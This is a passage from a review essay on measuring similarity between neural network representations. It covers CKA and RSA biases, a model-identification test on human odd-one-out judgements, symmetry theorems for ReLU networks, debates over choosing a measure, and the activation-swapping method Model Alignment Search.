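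Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, wouldn't solve the problem. In the network with two facts, the output depends on only two dimensions of the last hidden layer, so equal weighting would count mostly irrelevant activity. Lampinen and colleagues also accept that the high scores reflect a real similarity, since a network trained on both facts shares a computation with one trained on the easy fact alone. Variance can also affect later learning. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the two-fact network's activations to predict a label that both facts predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy fact if both were good predictors.

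The same bias may help explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come mainly from the easiest features, which make up most of the variance in each network. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that learning allows only a limited range of representations. Both could be true, and a high similarity score alone can't distinguish them.

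### Comparisons with a known answer

When two measures give conflicting results for a pair of networks, usually no independent fact shows which is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by making one of the networks themselves, so they know what result the comparison should give.

In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) treat one network, the teacher, as the system to be explained and compare student networks with it. For two-layer linear networks, they could calculate the result of training exactly. When the networks all learned the same task, their RSA similarity could be high or low depending on the size of their random starting weights. When wide networks learned two different tasks, their RSA similarity was low with small starting weights and high with large ones.

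A wide network with large starting weights can learn a task through many tiny adjustments that barely change its hidden layer. The distances between inputs in that layer then reflect the inputs themselves, whatever the task. With small starting weights, the task shapes the hidden layer much more. Grant and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on a simple task until their outputs matched. The RSA score did not consistently rise or fall as they increased the width or the starting weights, so there is no simple way to correct the score for either. They recommend treating width and starting weights as part of the hypothesis, like the design of the network.

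Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a larger test with 20 vision models and real human judgements from THINGS, a dataset in which people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. They fitted a linear map to each model's activations so that the similarities between them predicted people's choices as well as possible. The more similar two pictures are, the more likely the model is to pick the third as the odd one out. For example, if the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 1 for the dog and a truck, and 0 for the cat and the truck, softmax gives the truck a probability of 0.67 of being the odd one out, the cat 0.24 and the dog 0.09.

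Avitan and Golan then replaced the human participants with one of the models. They adjusted its probabilities so that its answers would vary about as much as people's, then sampled artificial answers from them. They fitted new linear maps to these answers for all 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers. If the method works, that model should be the best at predicting answers about new pictures.

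The method identified the right model less than 20% of the time with a few thousand artificial answers, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic. A version of ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained to match images with text often ranked first on answers that other models had produced. Four models had an average rank worse than second on their own answers.

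The fitted maps caused much of the confusion. They moved every model's geometry towards the arrangement that best fits human judgements, which made the models harder to tell apart. The models whose geometry had to change most were the hardest to identify. Giving every map the same number of adjustable weights did not help. More restricted maps made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. On the real human data, the most flexible maps brought several models close to the best possible accuracy, and none was clearly the best.

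A similarity measure with no fitted parameters, such as CKA, may do better at this kind of test. Avitan and Golan describe earlier work by Han and colleagues, who compared networks directly with other networks, without noise. CKA ranked the right design first when it was among the candidates, but did poorly at distinguishing whether a missing design was a convolutional network or a Transformer. Neuroscience is closer to the case where the right design is missing, since none of the candidate models is a brain.

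These percentages depend on the task and the set of models, and adding ten more models lowered the best result to about 70%. Brain recordings contain different information from choices between pictures, so the success rate for them could be higher or lower. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing test pictures that the models disagree about, which could help tell the models apart without making the maps less flexible.

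### What theory leaves open about hidden layers

If a theorem described every change to a hidden layer that leaves a network's behaviour intact, a similarity measure could ignore exactly those changes, and the theorem could replace some of these tests. The identifiability theorem describes such changes only for the last representation, and only under certain conditions. Braun and colleagues describe them completely for two-layer linear networks, with any training data and any training method. They could study nonlinear networks only through examples and simulations.

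Mathematicians have fully described when two sets of weights give the same function in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Except in special cases, this happens only if we can turn one set into the other by reordering and rescaling units. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, write that no general description exists for networks with more hidden layers. They provide a description for a class of networks with two hidden layers.

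The second hidden layer adds new ways to change the weights without changing the network's function, because it can block the effect of units in the first. A ReLU unit is off for some inputs and on for others, and the boundary between them normally produces a bend in the network's output. But if every unit in the second layer is off everywhere along that boundary, the bend never reaches the output. The first unit's weights may then be able to change without affecting the network's function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also built networks in which no pair of neighbouring layers allows such extra changes when considered alone, but the whole network does. We therefore can't always find these changes by examining one layer at a time.

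For deeper networks, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that any ReLU design with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling units. But a design can also have regions where the weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no unit is redundant. The theorem does not establish which kind of region training tends to reach. For networks whose units compute polynomials, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar result from a conjecture that has been proved in some special cases but is still open in general.

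Even in the best case, networks that compute the same function can differ in the geometry that CKA measures, because a rescaling like the one that turns *H* into *S* lowers CKA without changing the output. A measure that matched individual units and ignored their scales would avoid this problem. But in networks whose hidden layers can vary in more ways without affecting the output, that measure could still detect some of this variation.

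These results also require the networks to have the same design and identical outputs for every input. Nielsen and colleagues showed how much weaker such guarantees can become when the outputs match only approximately.

### Choosing between measures

Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that choosing a measure means assuming something about how a system works. Her main example is the choice within RSA between two ways to compare activations. Suppose three units respond to an apple with (1, 2, 3), to a pear with (2, 4, 6) and to a hammer with (3, 2, 1).

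| Distance | Apple to pear | Apple to hammer |
|---|---|---|
| One minus correlation | 0 | 2 |
| Straight-line | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The apple and the pear are identical by correlation, and the hammer is as different from them as possible. But by straight-line distance, the apple is closer to the hammer than to the pear. Correlation leaves out the overall strength of a response, so using it means assuming that later stages of processing rely only on the pattern across units. Using straight-line distance means assuming that strength matters too. We can't tell from the activations which assumption is correct, because that depends on what the later stages do with them.

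The choice of similarity measure can change a scientific conclusion. Grujičić describes a study by Ramírez and colleagues, who scanned people's brains while showing them faces turned to five different angles. They asked whether each neuron in a face-selective area responds to one preferred angle or responds alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45° left and 45° right. The correlation-based analysis favoured the first hypothesis, but with straight-line distance the data fitted both equally well.

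Two systems can also have similar geometry while representing different things. If objects with similar shapes tend to have similar textures, a system that uses shape and one that uses texture may arrange the same pictures in similar ways. Grujičić points out that people rely mainly on shape and many image classifiers rely mainly on texture, yet the geometry of such classifiers is similar to that of the human brain area for recognising objects.

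She proposes testing whether a measure predicts how similarly different networks perform a task, including the errors they make on unusual pictures. If two networks score as highly similar but perform differently, the measure has probably missed something relevant. Bo and colleagues have since run a similar test, which helped separate good measures from poor ones. But no measure in the ReSi benchmark was best for text, images and graphs alike, so such tests have not produced a general rule for choosing a measure.

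Grant and colleagues argue that the right way to compare networks depends on the purpose, such as matching individual neurons or predicting how a system will respond to new kinds of input. For example, an engineer fitting a new linear probe can often ignore an invertible linear map between two networks' activations, but an engineer reusing an existing probe can't, because that probe was fitted to activations in their original arrangement.

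This reply works well when the purpose is that specific. It helps less when the question is whether a network and a brain recognise objects in the same way, because people can disagree about which differences would matter. For that question, Grujičić thinks the best test is an intervention, in which researchers change the activity and observe the effect on performance.

### Swapping activations between networks

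Ordinary probes and similarity scores can't tell whether a network uses what they find. In Usama and Chang's experiment, for example, removing the directions that a probe relied on changed few of the models' answers. Satchel Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, therefore proposes comparing only the parts of the activations that affect behaviour. (This is not the Grant of the teacher–student study.) The method has four steps:

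1. Give each network its own rotation, which rearranges its activations so that the first *k* coordinates can hold the information that matters for the task and the rest can hold everything else.
2. Run the two networks on different inputs. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates in one network (the target) with those from the other (the source), then undo the target's rotation.
3. Let the target continue from these altered activations, and compare its output with what it should produce if it now had the source's information.
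4. Adjust the rotations to make the output correct as often as possible, while the weights of both networks stay frozen.

If *h* and *h*′ are the activations of the target and the source, *Q* and *Q*′ are their rotations, and *P* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero, the altered activations are

*Q*⁻¹[(*I* − *P*)*Qh* + *PQ*′*h*′]

Each rotation can also include one overall scale factor. Training includes swaps in both directions and swaps between two inputs to the same network. The swaps within a network help keep irrelevant activity out of the first *k* rotated coordinates. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in the less accurate direction.

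Suppose two networks have the representations *H* and *S*, and both readouts use only the sign of the second unit. We can choose rotations that make this unit the first coordinate and set *k* to 1. The second unit is 1 or −1 in both networks, so every swap gives the right label. The tenfold stretch of the first unit lowers CKA to 0.71 but doesn't affect the results of the swaps.

Grant tested the method mainly on small networks that count. Each network reads a series of symbols that stand for objects, then produces the same number of response symbols. If a network that has read two objects receives the relevant coordinates from one that has read five, it should produce five responses. Recurrent networks keep a running summary of the input, and swaps between them worked well when the networks differed only in their random seeds.

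Replacing activations with Model Alignment Search worked poorly between recurrent networks and Transformers, although the same layers were fairly similar by CKA and RSA. It failed because these Transformers recount the objects from the earlier symbols at each step, so replacing the activations at one step does not replace the count. In this case, Model Alignment Search detected a difference in how the networks count that the geometric scores missed.

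Grant also compared swapping with stitching. Swaps between the recurrent networks needed about four dimensions to work well, whereas a stitch restricted to two worked almost perfectly. A stitch can draw on activity that the sending network doesn't use, and it needs only one pattern that produces each output. Swapping leaves the rest of the target's activations in place, so the new coordinates have to work alongside them. Comparing ten networks by swapping also takes only ten fitted rotations, while stitching every pair in both directions takes 90 fitted maps.

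In another test, some networks learned to round the count to a multiple of three or to give its remainder when divided by four. Swapping the count between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swapping it within one network, which suggests that the task affects how a network represents number.

Grant also fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but swaps between two non-toxic models did not work significantly better than the mixed swaps. Grant suggests that comparing a new model with known toxic ones could help reveal harmful behaviour, but the experiment used only three training runs of each kind.

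The coordinates that the method swaps may also contain irrelevant activity. As with stitching, swaps between two classifiers could succeed just because both place their classes in tight clusters, even if they use different evidence. Counting is a harder test because the network has to use the swapped information over several steps.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to alter in an intervention with the same variance-based tools that miss weakly represented features. They also note that a strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, which may make the altered part look like the only one that mattered. Model Alignment Search partly avoids the first problem by training its rotations on behaviour, but it can find only information that affects the behaviour being tested.

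Brains pose a further difficulty because researchers can often record neural activity but not replace it. Grant's variant for this case trains the swapped activations to resemble recorded activity that accompanied the desired behaviour. In a simulation that treated one network as a brain, this worked better than stitching for swaps into that network. Grant could check the result only because the "brain" was a network. With a real brain, researchers would still have to stimulate neurons to find out whether the match affected behaviour.
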